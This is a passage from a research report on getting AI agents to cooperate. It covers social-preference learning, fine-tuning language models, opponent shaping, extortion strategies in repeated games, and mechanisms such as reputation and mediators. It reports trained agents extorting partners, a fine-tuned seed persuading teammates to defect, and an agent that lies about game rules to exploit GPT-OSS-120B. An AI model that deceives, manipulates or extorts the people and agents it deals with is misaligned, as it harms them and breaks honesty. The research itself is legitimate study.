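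In a version of Clean Up where half of all cleaning attempts failed, two agents that combined altruism with a preference for equality both learned to clean in 9 of 10 runs. Inequity-averse agents did so in 2 runs, and neither selfish agents nor agents rewarded with the group's average ever did. The total reward was about 70 percent higher than with the next best method. When cleaning always worked, the lead shrank to 6 runs against 3. Wei and colleagues varied the two parameters separately and found that altruism increased the amount of cleaning and the preference for equality spread it more evenly. In these comparisons the agents gave their own return a weight of 0.3 and their partner's 0.7, so a selfish partner could probably have exploited them easily.

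All these methods let each agent read the others' rewards, which agents with different owners could rarely do. Mohamed and colleagues instead trained agents that see what the others observe and do, but receive only their own rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward for an event such as eating an apple, and uses that prediction to estimate another agent's reward when it sees that agent eat one. It then uses the estimate in an ordinary social preference. The researchers tested this method on three games, with eight new training runs each, against selfish learners and learners that could see the true rewards.

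In Escape Room, at least three of five agents must each give up 1 point to pull a lever before those at the door can leave and earn 10 points each, so the best possible total is 17. Selfish learners never pulled the lever and earned nothing. The best agents with estimated rewards reached 17, as did agents that saw the true rewards. In Commons Harvest, an altruistic version of the agents with estimated rewards doubled the selfish learners' total, but agents that saw the true rewards collected more.

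Clean Up showed how differently two groups can share a similar harvest. Altruists that saw the true rewards collected the most apples, 1,530, but the two poorest of the five agents did 96 percent of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. Inequity-averse agents that estimated each other's rewards collected about 12 percent less, and each did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. An altruist that only adds up payoffs has no objection to the first arrangement. (A later section compares criteria of fairness.)

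When agents could see only part of the map, cooperation collapsed in the inequity-averse version but not in the best altruistic version. The main tests assumed that all agents value the same events equally. When two of the five agents valued apples twice as much as the others did, the method still produced cooperation, but the agents did not leave more apples for those who valued them more.

### Prompts and fine-tuning for language models

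The owner of a language model can write concern for others into its prompt, but whoever runs the agent can also remove it. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples or rewards, puts that concern into the model itself.

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, fine-tuned models with moral rewards in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Some rewards were utilitarian (based on the total payoff) and others were deontological (based on a rule). The training could make an agent unlearn a selfish strategy, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other small games. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games were too similar to show that the models had learned a general moral outlook.

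Designers can also use a utility function to calculate training examples. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), researchers wrote one utility function for a selfish agent and another for a moral one, worked out the best move under each in a Prisoner's Dilemma with alternating moves, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the answers. This makes the intended preference explicit, though a model trained on a few choices may apply it differently in other situations.

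A different approach is to penalise particular failures. In *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026) subtract three penalties from an agent's payoff, for how much hostile opponents can gain at its expense, for collusion and for costs to others. They fine-tuned two small models on examples of expert play, then trained them further with the penalties, in five games that included auctions and negotiation.

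The examples alone sometimes made a model easier to exploit. In one negotiation game, the extra payoff that hostile opponents got from Gemma 4 rose from 0.06 to 6.03 because the model had learned to give way too readily. Training with the penalties cut this to 0.14 and raised the model's own payoff above its original level. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Qwen 3.5's figure fell from 5 to 3.1 after the examples and to 1.25 after the penalties. These figures cover only the opponents the researchers chose, and a cleverer opponent might gain more. Longer training could also undo the improvement. In a simple form of poker, the test opponents could not exploit Qwen partway through training, but they could by the end.

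### One cooperative member in a team

A designer may not need to train every agent if concern can spread by conversation. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests this in the Red-Black Game, a Prisoner's Dilemma between two teams of five language models. In each of ten rounds, each team's members speak in turn, then vote on whether to cooperate. Each team gets 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. These points are multiplied by three in round 5, five in round 8 and ten in round 10.

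The researchers had a larger model generate arguments for cooperation, kept the ones that appealed to collective welfare, and fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on them. They then teamed this "seed" agent with four unmodified copies of the same model. In story settings that were not in the seed's training data, the team's cooperation rate rose from 24.8 to 62.2 percent. With five seeds, it reached 95.6 percent. Five agents fine-tuned the same way on general reasoning problems cooperated only 31 percent of the time, so the increase came from the content of the examples.

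The seed's arguments mattered much more than its vote. When a lone seed could announce its choice but not give reasons, cooperation fell to 38 percent. Some of the effect lasted after the seed was removed. In teams that had reached a high cooperation rate with one seed, replacing it with an unmodified agent lowered the rate from 92.6 to 64.3 percent. The remaining agents could still see the previous round's result, so they may have kept cooperating because it had worked, without having adopted the seed's reasons.

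A good prompt can do as much as this training. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, influenced its teammates more than the seed did, but only when the researchers told it to promote cooperation. Fine-tuning, however, worked even when the prompt discouraged cooperation. In Sugarscape, a simulation in which 100 agents need two resources and trade in pairs, the researchers told every agent to exploit the others. Fine-tuned agents completed a trade in 91.5 percent of their interactions, compared with 21.6 percent for unmodified agents. The fine-tuned agents all had the same training and interacted only with each other, so this test doesn't show how they would fare against agents that actually exploit others.

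A cooperative minority also had much less influence when agents met only in pairs. In Sugarscape, trade among the unmodified agents hardly improved until seeds made up half of the population. In the Red-Black Game, a seed speaks to its whole team at once, and its listeners share its payoff. They therefore have no reason to suspect it of arguing for a rival's benefit, whereas an agent from another firm might.

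The seed's training also left out arguments for retaliation. A team that always cooperated against one that always defected would finish with −150 points, compared with −75 if it had defected too, so more cooperation is not always better for the team.

### Exploitation and selection

The main objection to making agents care about one another's payoffs is that other agents will take advantage of them. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) reports that earlier research on language models found that ethical constraints can encourage cooperation but may also make models easier for self-interested agents to exploit.

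Over time, exploitation can also remove the concerned agents. Suppose a share *x* of a population cooperates unconditionally in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rest defect, and agents meet at random. A cooperator earns 2*x* on average and a defector earns 1 + 2*x*. The defector is always ahead by 1, however common cooperators are. If owners copy whichever agents earn more, the cooperators disappear, and the defectors who remain earn 1 each instead of 2. (A later section reports how CoopEval simulated such selection among language models.)

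This objection applies most strongly to unconditional altruism, and there are three main replies to it.

**Conditional concern.** An agent's concern for its partner can depend on the partner cooperating. If concerned agents in the population above could recognise each other and defected on everyone else, they would earn 1 + *x* on average and selfish agents would earn 1, so selection would favour concern.

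*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) presents a learning agent that works without such recognition. The agent uses its own rewards to learn the value of each combination of its action and its partner's. It then predicts how the partner will respond to its action and estimates the partner's result by calculating what it would get if their roles were reversed. It adds this estimate to its own value in cooperative mode and subtracts it in defecting mode. If the partner's actions fall too far short of what a cooperative partner would do, the agent defects for a fixed number of steps and then tries cooperating again.

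In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each agent a payoff of 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. An agent that stayed in cooperative mode received 0.7 per round, while the selfish learner it played against received 3.7. When the agent could switch modes, the selfish learner came to cooperate, and their joint payoff was 5.99 out of 6, compared with 2 for two selfish learners. Joint payoffs also rose from 4 to 7.98 out of 8 in a Stag Hunt and from 14 to 16.8 out of 20 in a Traveler's Dilemma, even though both agents were still learning.

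This is good evidence that withdrawing concern can protect an agent, but only in two-player games, where it is obvious who defected. Switching also helped less in a small version of Clean Up. A selfish learner and an always-cooperative partner had a joint reward of 18, compared with 16 when the partner could switch and 14 for two selfish learners, but these differences were within the variation between runs. Punishing a partner does little good if the pair mainly struggles to divide the work.

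If every developer followed a common standard and gave its agents the same concern for others, there would be no selfish agents to exploit them. The experiments by Wei, Mohamed and their colleagues show roughly what this could achieve, because all the agents in a group had the same kind of preference. They don't show whether developers would keep to the standard. In a population of cooperators, a developer that secretly removes the concern from its agent raises that agent's payoff from 2 to 3. To deter this, the expected penalty would have to exceed 1 per game, so if inspectors caught one violation in four, the fine would have to exceed 4 per game.

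Hsing and colleagues also used the same fine-tuning procedure to train a seed that argued for defection. A model could therefore meet the standard when its developer released it and lose its concern for others through later fine-tuning, so inspectors would need to test the agents that people actually use.

**Protected groups.** Cooperative agents could also deal mainly with each other. Suppose a fraction *k* of every agent's meetings is with its own kind and the rest are random. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, unconditional cooperators earn more than defectors if *k* is above one half, whatever their share of the population, so a group doesn't need to exclude outsiders completely. Morri and colleagues cite experiments in which agents chose partners by their past behaviour and learned to favour cooperators, which is one way to form such a group without a central gatekeeper.

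However, admitting a single bad agent can do great damage. When Hsing and colleagues placed their defecting seed in a team of unmodified Llama models, cooperation fell from 62 to 13 percent. The seed did this by persuading its teammates to defect, whereas the selfish newcomer in Commons Harvest harmed its group by taking the last apples. A group that checks only its members' past actions would miss an agent that cooperates while persuading others to defect.

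## Learning that takes other learners into account

Morri and colleagues protected their agents by building into the learning rule a response that withdraws cooperation from a partner that defects. A selfish agent might also discover this response on its own, if it took into account that its partner learns from its behavior. An independent learner adjusts only its own probability of cooperating, *p*, and treats its partner's probability, *q*, as fixed, even though its current actions may affect *q* later.

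Opponent shaping is learning that takes this influence into account, where "opponent" means any other agent, including one worth cooperating with. An agent that only predicts works out where its opponent's next update will lead and chooses the best reply, treating the update as given. An agent that shapes also works out how its own behavior would change that update. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, prediction doesn't help, since defecting is the better reply to every *q*.

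### The LOLA update, step by step

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, the first method of this kind for reinforcement learners. In its derivation, θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two agents' policies, and *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the agents' returns.

1. An independent learner holds θ₂ fixed and changes θ₁ in the direction that raises *V*₁. That direction is the ordinary gradient, ∂*V*₁/∂θ₁.
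2. A LOLA agent assumes that its partner learns in this way, so the partner's next step will be Δθ₂ = η × ∂*V*₂/∂θ₂, where η is the size of the step.
3. The LOLA agent tries to raise its return after that step, *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). For a small step, this is roughly *V*₁ + Δθ₂ × ∂*V*₁/∂θ₂.
4. It differentiates this expression with respect to θ₁, remembering that Δθ₂ itself depends on θ₁. This gives the direction

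∂*V*₁/∂θ₁ + η × ∂*V*₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²*V*₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂.

In the extra term, ∂*V*₁/∂θ₂ measures how much agent 1 gains when its partner's policy changes. The last factor measures how much agent 1's own policy affects the partner's incentive to make that change. Together they push agent 1 to act in ways that give its partner an incentive to benefit agent 1. LOLA omits one more term that full differentiation would add, the one a pure predictor would use.

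### Why shaping needs repeated play

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the partner's average payoff is 1 + 2*p* − *q*. Its slope in *q* is −1 for every value of *p*, so agent 1 can't change the partner's incentive. LOLA's extra term is therefore zero, so a LOLA agent learns to defect just as an independent learner does.

The term is zero only because *R* + *P* equals *T* + *S* in this table. If the temptation payoff *T* were 2.5 instead of 3, the partner's slope would be −1 + 0.5*p*, which agent 1 could influence. But the slope would be negative for every *p*, so an independent learner would still end up defecting.

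Suppose the game repeats and agent 1 can react. It cooperates with probability *a* after its partner has cooperated and with probability *b* after its partner has defected. The partner cooperates with probability *q* in every round. With returns measured as discounted averages per round, the partner's slope becomes 2γ(*a* − *b*) − 1. Cooperating still lowers the partner's immediate payoff by 1, but it now raises the chance that agent 1 will cooperate in the next round, which would give the partner 2.

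The table shows how agent 1 would change its policy if *a*, *b* and *q* all start at 0.5 and γ is 0.96, the discount factor that Foerster and colleagues used.

| Agent 1's probability of cooperating | Ordinary gradient | LOLA's extra term |
|---|---|---|
| After the partner cooperates (*a*) | −0.48 | +3.84η |
| After the partner defects (*b*) | −0.48 | −3.84η |

An independent learner lowers both probabilities. A LOLA agent with η above 0.125 raises *a* and lowers *b*, which moves it toward tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the partner's last move. Once *a* − *b* is large enough to make the partner's slope positive, the partner learns to cooperate.

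### What LOLA achieves and where it fails

Foerster and colleagues tested pairs of learners in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with 3 subtracted from each standard payoff. The table shows average payoffs per round with the 3 added back, listing the row learner's first.

| | Partner learns independently | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Learns independently** | 1.01, 1.01 | 1.46, 1.72 |
| **Uses LOLA** | 1.72, 1.46 | 1.96, 1.96 |

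An owner who chooses between these two learning rules does better with LOLA whatever the other owner chooses. By contrast, choosing whether to train an agent on the group's total was itself a Prisoner's Dilemma. A more elaborate learner, which assumed that its partner used LOLA, got only 1.83 against a LOLA agent, so this extra assumption brought no gain. Foerster and colleagues left open whether a method other than following gradients could exploit LOLA.

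They also tried the Coin Game, where a player gets a point for taking any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin is the other player's colour. Independent learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80 percent of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour. This fell to about 60 percent when each agent had to infer its partner's policy from the partner's actions instead of reading the policy directly.

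The drop is a practical problem because the formula uses the partner's policy and payoff gradient, and a rival firm is unlikely to share either. LOLA also models only one learning step ahead and relies on second derivatives, which are hard to estimate reliably from sampled play.

A different fault appears when two LOLA agents meet, because each wrongly assumes that the other is an independent learner. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) demonstrates the failure in the Tandem game and traces it to agents that push ahead because they expect the other to give way. Two agents choose numbers *x* and *y*, and the first gets 2*x* − (*x* + *y*)² while the second gets 2*y* − (*x* + *y*)². Each has a reason to raise its own number, but a large sum hurts both. If the agents choose equal numbers, independent learners settle at a sum of 1 and each gets 0, while LOLA agents with learning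 steps of size 0.1 settle at a sum of about 1.31 and each gets about −0.41.

*COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) tries to make the agents' assumptions agree. It trains two neural networks, one for each agent's update, until each update is the right shaping step given the other. The calculation can diverge if each agent instead assumes that its partner uses LOLA, then that the partner assumes this too, and so on.

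This helped in several games. In a simple Ultimatum game, one player proposes to divide $10 either 5–5 or 8–2, and the other may reject the unfair split, which leaves both with nothing. When the agents assumed large learning steps, COLA was the only method tested that consistently reached the fair split. With small steps, every method reached the unfair one. In Chicken, agents using the usual approximate form of LOLA crashed, while those using COLA swerved if the assumed steps were large.

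But Willi and colleagues proved that consistent agents can still overshoot in the Tandem game, so mistaken assumptions about the partner do not fully explain overshooting. COLA still needs access to the other agent's payoff function and gradients.

### Treating the partner's training as a game

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, removed the need to differentiate through the partner's learning. Their method, M-FOS, plays a "meta-game" in which each step is a whole episode of the original game:

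1. M-FOS observes the policies that both agents just used, or a record of their play, and chooses its own policy for the next episode.
2. The agents play the episode.
3. The partner updates its policy in its usual way, and the next step begins.
4. After a series of episodes (100 in the simplest games), M-FOS adds up its payoffs and uses ordinary reinforcement learning or evolutionary search to improve how it chooses policies.

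M-FOS therefore works without information about how its partner learns, and it can take a loss now to influence the partner many updates later. However, it needs data from many runs of its partners' training. A developer can collect this data in simulation, but not easily from another firm's agent.

Two M-FOS agents can also train together without either making a false assumption about the other. Because the result depends heavily on where they start, Lu and colleagues first trained M-FOS against independent learners, then gradually replaced those learners with other M-FOS agents. The M-FOS agents learned to cooperate and scored higher than pairs of LOLA agents.

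However, M-FOS learned to take as much as it could from independent learners, and it also exploited LOLA. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) likewise describes M-FOS as commonly exploiting independent learners and reciprocating with copies of itself.

### How extortion works

A shaper benefits when its partner cooperates, but it has no reason to cooperate more than it must. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson found strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that exploit this imbalance. These extortion strategies ensure that the extortioner's gain over mutual defection is a fixed multiple of its partner's gain, yet the partner still does best by cooperating.

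With the payoffs used here, one such strategy is to defect after the partner defects and to cooperate with probability 5/7 after the partner cooperates. If the partner cooperates in a fraction *q* of all rounds, the extortioner cooperates in a fraction 5*q*/7. In the long run, the extortioner averages 1 + (9/7)*q* and the partner averages 1 + (3/7)*q*, so the extortioner's gain over mutual defection is three times its partner's, however the partner behaves. The partner can punish the extortioner by reducing *q*, but this also lowers its own payoff. Because the partner's payoff rises with *q*, an independent learner in that position learns to cooperate in every round.

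Changing the 5/7 gives a range of strategies, from tit-for-tat to near-total exploitation.

| Chance of cooperating after the partner cooperates | Shaper's payoff | Payoff to a partner that learns independently |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (tit-for-tat) | 2 | 2 |
| 71% (5/7) | 2.29 | 1.43 |
| 55% | 2.45 | 1.10 |
| 40% | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the partner no longer gains from cooperating, so it learns to defect. The shaper does best just above 50 percent, where the partner gains almost nothing from cooperating but still learns to do it. Escaping mutual defection therefore doesn't ensure a fair division of the gains, because the shaper gets more from an unfair one.

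A partner can resist being shaped if it also takes the shaper's learning into account. By refusing to cooperate on bad terms, it can give the shaper a reason to offer better ones. But it has to accept lower payoffs in the meantime, and this only works if the shaper is still learning.

### Language models that shape each other

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether a language model could shape another model's training. Its method, ShapeLLM, builds on the simplified form of M-FOS in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), in which a single recurrent network kept its memory from one episode to the next. ShapeLLM puts this memory into the prompt, which gives the shaper each player's last move and a running count of each outcome.

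Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. They played series of five 20-round episodes. The partner learned from its payoffs after each episode. The shaper updated only at the end of each series, so that it could learn which behaviour had changed its partner in a useful way.

| Game | Two independent learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
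| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching Pennies (zero-sum) | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In this Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and its partner gets 0. An extortioner that leaves its partner no worse off than mutual defection can get at most about 3.67. The shaper got more than that because its partner had learned to cooperate while the shaper nearly always defected. The partner could have raised its payoff from 0.10 to at least 1 by always defecting, so this outcome is not an equilibrium. It depends on the partner failing to learn to defect, which more exploration or longer training might correct.

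In Chicken, the partners of the other learners swerved in some runs and drove straight in others, which is why both averaged 2. The shaper began driving straight early in training, and its partner learned to swerve. To check whether the shaper's advantage came only from its longer memory, the researchers gave one independent learner a record of the current episode. This made no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, the learner with the record seemed to benefit at first, but it lost every time when the researchers changed its partner's action labels, which also changed the partner's initial behaviour.

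Shaping also solved a coordination problem, the Stag Hunt. Pairs of independent learners ended up hunting hare in 90 percent of runs, whereas every run with a shaper ended with both players hunting stag. This Stag Hunt is easier than the one used in this report, because two hare hunters get only 1 each instead of 3. A player should hunt stag if its partner does so more than half the time, while in the report's version the partner must do so more than three quarters of the time.

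The cooperative result in the last row required a change to the shaper's reward. The researchers doubled its payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, so it no longer gained by defecting on a cooperator. When they instead rewarded it with the sum of both payoffs, it cooperated while its partner defected. The same learning method produced exploitation, mutual cooperation or self-sacrifice, depending on the shaper's reward.

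Garcia Segura and colleagues used one small model that answered with a single word or letter. It is still unknown whether larger models can do the same, or can shape each other more effectively by talking. The danger they point to applies only to agents that keep training on their interactions with others.

### When mutual extortion turns into cooperation

When two extortioners both stick to the 5/7 strategy, each cooperates less often than the other did in the previous round, until neither cooperates and both get 1. Suppose each can switch to cooperating unconditionally. If only one switches, it gets 1.43 and the other gets 2.29, and if both do, they get 2 each. With only these two options, the agents are playing Chicken, so if one can commit to extortion first, the other does best by cooperating unconditionally.

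In 2025, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues proposed learning-aware policy gradients, which extend an agent's time horizon across several of its partner's updates, as M-FOS does. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) write in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that this earlier work explains cooperation in two stages. First, agents learn to extort by meeting independent learners, which draws them away from mutual defection. Then, when these agents meet each other, each pressures the other to cooperate more. The population therefore has to contain both independent learners and learning-aware agents.

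Weis and colleagues asked whether the same thing could happen without separate classes of fast learners and slow shapers. Their agents are small neural networks that can adapt in context, meaning they change their behaviour in response to what has happened in the current episode while their weights stay fixed. The agents trained in 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, with 1 subtracted from each of the standard payoffs. In half of the episodes, an agent played another learning agent. In the other half, it played a simple player with random but fixed probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had.

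Agents trained in this mixed population learned to cooperate with each other. This happened both with a standard reinforcement learning method and with a new one, in which an agent learns to predict the whole interaction and simulates 15 rounds ahead before it acts. To find out why, the researchers separated the process into stages:

1. They trained an agent only against the simple players. It learned to work out within an episode how its partner behaved and to choose the best reply.
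2. They froze that agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. Because the frozen agent adapted to whatever it met, the new agent could steer it into cooperating on unfair terms.
3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each responded to the other's pressure by cooperating more within the episode, and the changes to their weights then reinforced this.

An agent that adapts quickly can be extorted for the same reason an independent learner can. Both follow their own interest from moment to moment, and a partner can influence which actions serve that interest.

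The agents ended up defecting against each other when the researchers either removed the simple players from the mixed population or told each agent what kind of partner it had. Without the simple players, the agents had little reason to learn to adapt. Agents that were told their partner's type didn't need to find it out by playing, so an agent that knew it faced another learner could defect from the first round without losing the benefit of testing an unknown partner.

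The result was less reliable with the standard learning method. Two extortioners trained against each other first moved toward cooperation, but in some runs they later fell back into mutual defection. Weis and colleagues suggest that their approach could scale to language models, which already adapt in context and train on varied material, but they have demonstrated the approach only with small networks in one game.

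### Training language models to reciprocate

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that ordinary multi-agent training makes language models greedy. They trained models from several families in three repeated games, each model on its own rewards. All of the models ended up with payoffs close to those of mutual greed, even the ones that cooperated at first.

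Their remedy adapts a shaping method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the agent's average. Ordinary training makes actions with a high advantage for the agent more likely. Advantage Alignment adds a second term, the partner's advantage multiplied by a discounted sum of the agent's own past advantages. This term makes the agent more likely to help its partner if recent rounds have gone well for the agent, and more likely to hurt its partner if they have gone badly. Computing it requires both agents' rewards during training, but the finished model doesn't need them.

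In each round of Trust-and-Split, the hardest of the three games, each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10, and the other values them at 1. The players exchange one message each, then both say how many coins they want. If their requests add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to the requests. The players' combined payoff is highest if they tell the truth about their hands and give all the coins to whoever values them more. The table shows average payoffs per round for versions of Qwen 2.5 7B trained in three ways.

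| First player and second player | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward and own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards and summed rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed rewards and own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and summed rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

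Models trained on summed rewards do best among themselves but badly against a greedy partner. Advantage Alignment gives up some of that total reward for protection against greedy partners. If everyone else uses it, an owner gets 41.6 by adopting it too and 30.0 by training a greedy agent. If everyone else is greedy, an owner gets 26.2 by adopting it and 27.5 by training a greedy agent, a difference within the variation between runs. Advantage Alignment therefore changes the choice owners face into a Stag Hunt, where adopting it gives a higher expected reward once about one in ten partners has done so. In the last row, Advantage Alignment agents earn more than an overly generous partner, so they are not simply fair.

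Piche and colleagues also trained a new agent to beat a fixed opponent. When the opponent was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort, the agent learned to exploit it after about 50 training steps. One of its tricks was to claim that scissors beat rock, so that it appeared to value the coins more, and the larger model accepted the claim. Against a model trained with Advantage Alignment, the new agent found no better strategy than cooperating.

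This is stronger evidence than a test against a fixed set of greedy players, but the training was fragile. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, which helps explain why the average of 41.6 is well below 49.9. When the researchers applied the same settings to another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down and produced garbled output.

### More than two agents

LOLA's formula extends to any number of agents, as both Foerster and colleagues and *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* note. But the experiments described here with ShapeLLM, the language-model version of Advantage Alignment, and the mixed population of Weis and colleagues had only two agents playing at a time. Willi and colleagues leave larger games to future work.

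A simple extension of the Prisoner's Dilemma shows why shaping a group is harder than shaping one other agent. Suppose cooperating in a group of *N* agents still costs an agent 1 and produces a benefit of 2, which the other *N* − 1 agents share equally. One agent is a shaper, and the rest are independent learners that don't react to each other. The shaper's cooperation is worth at most 2/(*N* − 1) per round to each of them. This is 2 in a pair, which exceeds the cost of cooperating, but only 0.67 in a group of four, so the shaper alone can't make it worthwhile for the others to cooperate in every round. The shaper also can't withhold cooperation from one defector without punishing everyone else.

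The shaper regains its influence if it can direct its help to particular agents, because the group game then divides into separate pairs. Reciprocity can also work if everyone practises it. If each agent cooperates with a probability equal to the share of the others that cooperated in the previous round, one agent's cooperation spreads through the group and returns to that agent over many rounds. Cooperating is then in an agent's interest if the discount factor γ is above 1 − 1/*N*. At γ = 0.96, this holds for groups of up to 24, including groups too large for a lone shaper to teach to cooperate.

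## Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

A selfish agent that can shape its partner's learning may use that influence to extort the partner instead of cooperating on equal terms. The operator of a platform where agents meet controls the rules of their interaction, but usually not their goals or how they learn. It can match the same agents repeatedly, show them each other's records or enforce agreements between them. Such a rule change is a cooperation mechanism if it makes a cooperative outcome stable without making the agents less selfish.

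CoopEval, by Tewolde and colleagues, adds two conditions. The agents must remain free to act as they would have without the mechanism, and the mechanism can't bring in payoff from outside. (The next section covers payments from an outside designer.) Some familiar arrangements meet both conditions but don't solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, such as letting the agents talk beforehand or letting one publicly commit to its move first. A public coin toss resolves Chicken, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma an agent assigned to cooperate by the toss still gains 1 by defecting.

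### Meeting the same partner again

Suppose that after each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma there is another round with probability δ. At δ = 0.8, two agents play five rounds on average. Agents discount a round that may never happen just as they discount a delayed reward, so the earlier condition on the discount factor now applies to δ. If both agents use Grim Trigger, which permanently punishes a single defection, neither gains by defecting as long as δ is at least one half.

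For repetition to sustain cooperation, the agents must not know which round is the last. If they knew there would be exactly ten rounds, both would defect in the tenth because nothing follows it. Their conduct in the ninth then couldn't affect the tenth, so they would defect in the ninth too, and by the same reasoning in every earlier round.

Tit-for-tat is milder. It starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move, and it is famous for its success in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. Two agents that use it are also in equilibrium when δ is at least one half, but Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that this equilibrium is not subgame perfect. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its strategy at any point in the game, including points reached only if somebody broke the rule. This excludes threats that an agent would not want to carry out.

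Tit-for-tat contains such a threat. If one agent defects by accident, its partner must defect in the next round, and from then on the two take turns exploiting each other. At δ = 0.8, the partner averages 1.67 per round if it retaliates and 2 if it forgives, so it would rather forgive. An agent that expects forgiveness has less reason to cooperate. Grim Trigger doesn't have this problem, because once both agents defect, neither gains by returning to cooperation alone.

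Repetition also permits unfair arrangements. According to the folk theorem, a family of results about repeated games, sufficiently patient agents can sustain almost any feasible division that leaves each of them better off than it would be if the others acted to minimize its payoff. For instance, two agents could have an understanding that one may defect in every fourth round while the other keeps cooperating. The first would average 2.25 per round and the second 1.5. Both do better than under mutual defection, so neither wants to end the arrangement, although the second would prefer a different one.

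Conitzer and Oesterheld give two further reasons not to rely on repetition. Some games, such as a nuclear war, happen only once. Cooperation can also be brittle. In 2015, Moon and Conitzer modelled agents on a social network, where news of a defection travels from neighbour to neighbour and others may then turn against the defector. As they gradually changed the model's parameters, the largest group that could sustain cooperation dropped suddenly from everyone to no one.

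### Records that strangers can read

Two agents that will never meet again can still have a reason to cooperate if future partners learn what they did. Game theorists call this indirect reciprocity. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* compares it to online marketplaces where buyers consult a seller's ratings.

The simplest kind of record, called first-order, lists an agent's actions but not the circumstances. Suppose that everyone in a large population cooperates with partners who cooperated last time and defects on partners who didn't. An agent that follows this rule when it meets a known defector gets 1 more than it would by cooperating. But its own record now contains a defection, so if there is a next round, its next partner will defect on it and its payoff will be 2 lower. At δ = 0.8, this expected loss of 1.6 is larger than the gain of 1, so the agent does better by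 cooperating with the defector and leaving the punishment to others.

A second-order free-rider is an agent that cooperates but avoids the burden of punishing those that don't. If every agent behaves this way, defectors go unpunished and cooperating is no longer in an agent's interest.

Higher-order records solve this by showing whom an agent defected on. In their proof, Tewolde and colleagues use a rule called standing, which labels every agent "good" at the start. An agent becomes "bad" if it defects on a good partner, but a good agent that defects on a bad partner stays good. Under this rule, punishing a bad partner saves an agent 1 and doesn't lower its later payoffs. An agent that defects on a good partner gets 3 once and 1 in every later round, so cooperation is again stable when δ is at least one half.

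To apply the labels correctly, an agent needs to know its partner's past, the past of its partner's partners, and so on back to the first round. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation is still a Nash equilibrium when the records are only first-order, but that equilibrium may rest on threats the agents would prefer not to carry out.

### Delegating the move to a mediator

Agents may delegate their decision to a mediator, a third party that announces in advance what it will do in every case. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mediator could cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. Each agent can then cooperate, defect or delegate. Each cell of the payoff table gives the row agent's payoff first.

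| | Other delegates | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Cooperate** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Delegating gives an agent 1 more than defecting if the other agent also delegates, and the same payoff otherwise, so it weakly dominates defecting. The mediator achieves this in a single round and without payments, and it has no power over an agent that does not delegate.

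The same idea removes the risk from the Stag Hunt. If the mediator hunts stag when both agents delegate and hare when only one does, an agent that delegates gets at least 3 whatever its partner does, and 4 if its partner delegates too.

In larger groups, the mediator may have to cooperate only if every player delegates to it. In CoopEval's public goods game, three players can each put 1 unit into a pot, which grows by half and is then split equally among them. Each player ends up with 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. If the mediator contributed for two delegators even when the third player stayed out, those two would get 1 each and the outsider 2, so each player would rather be the outsider than join the other two. If the mediator contributes only when all three delegate, a player that stays out gets 1 instead of 1.5, so every player wants to join. But then a single player that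 refuses out of confusion prevents the whole group from cooperating.

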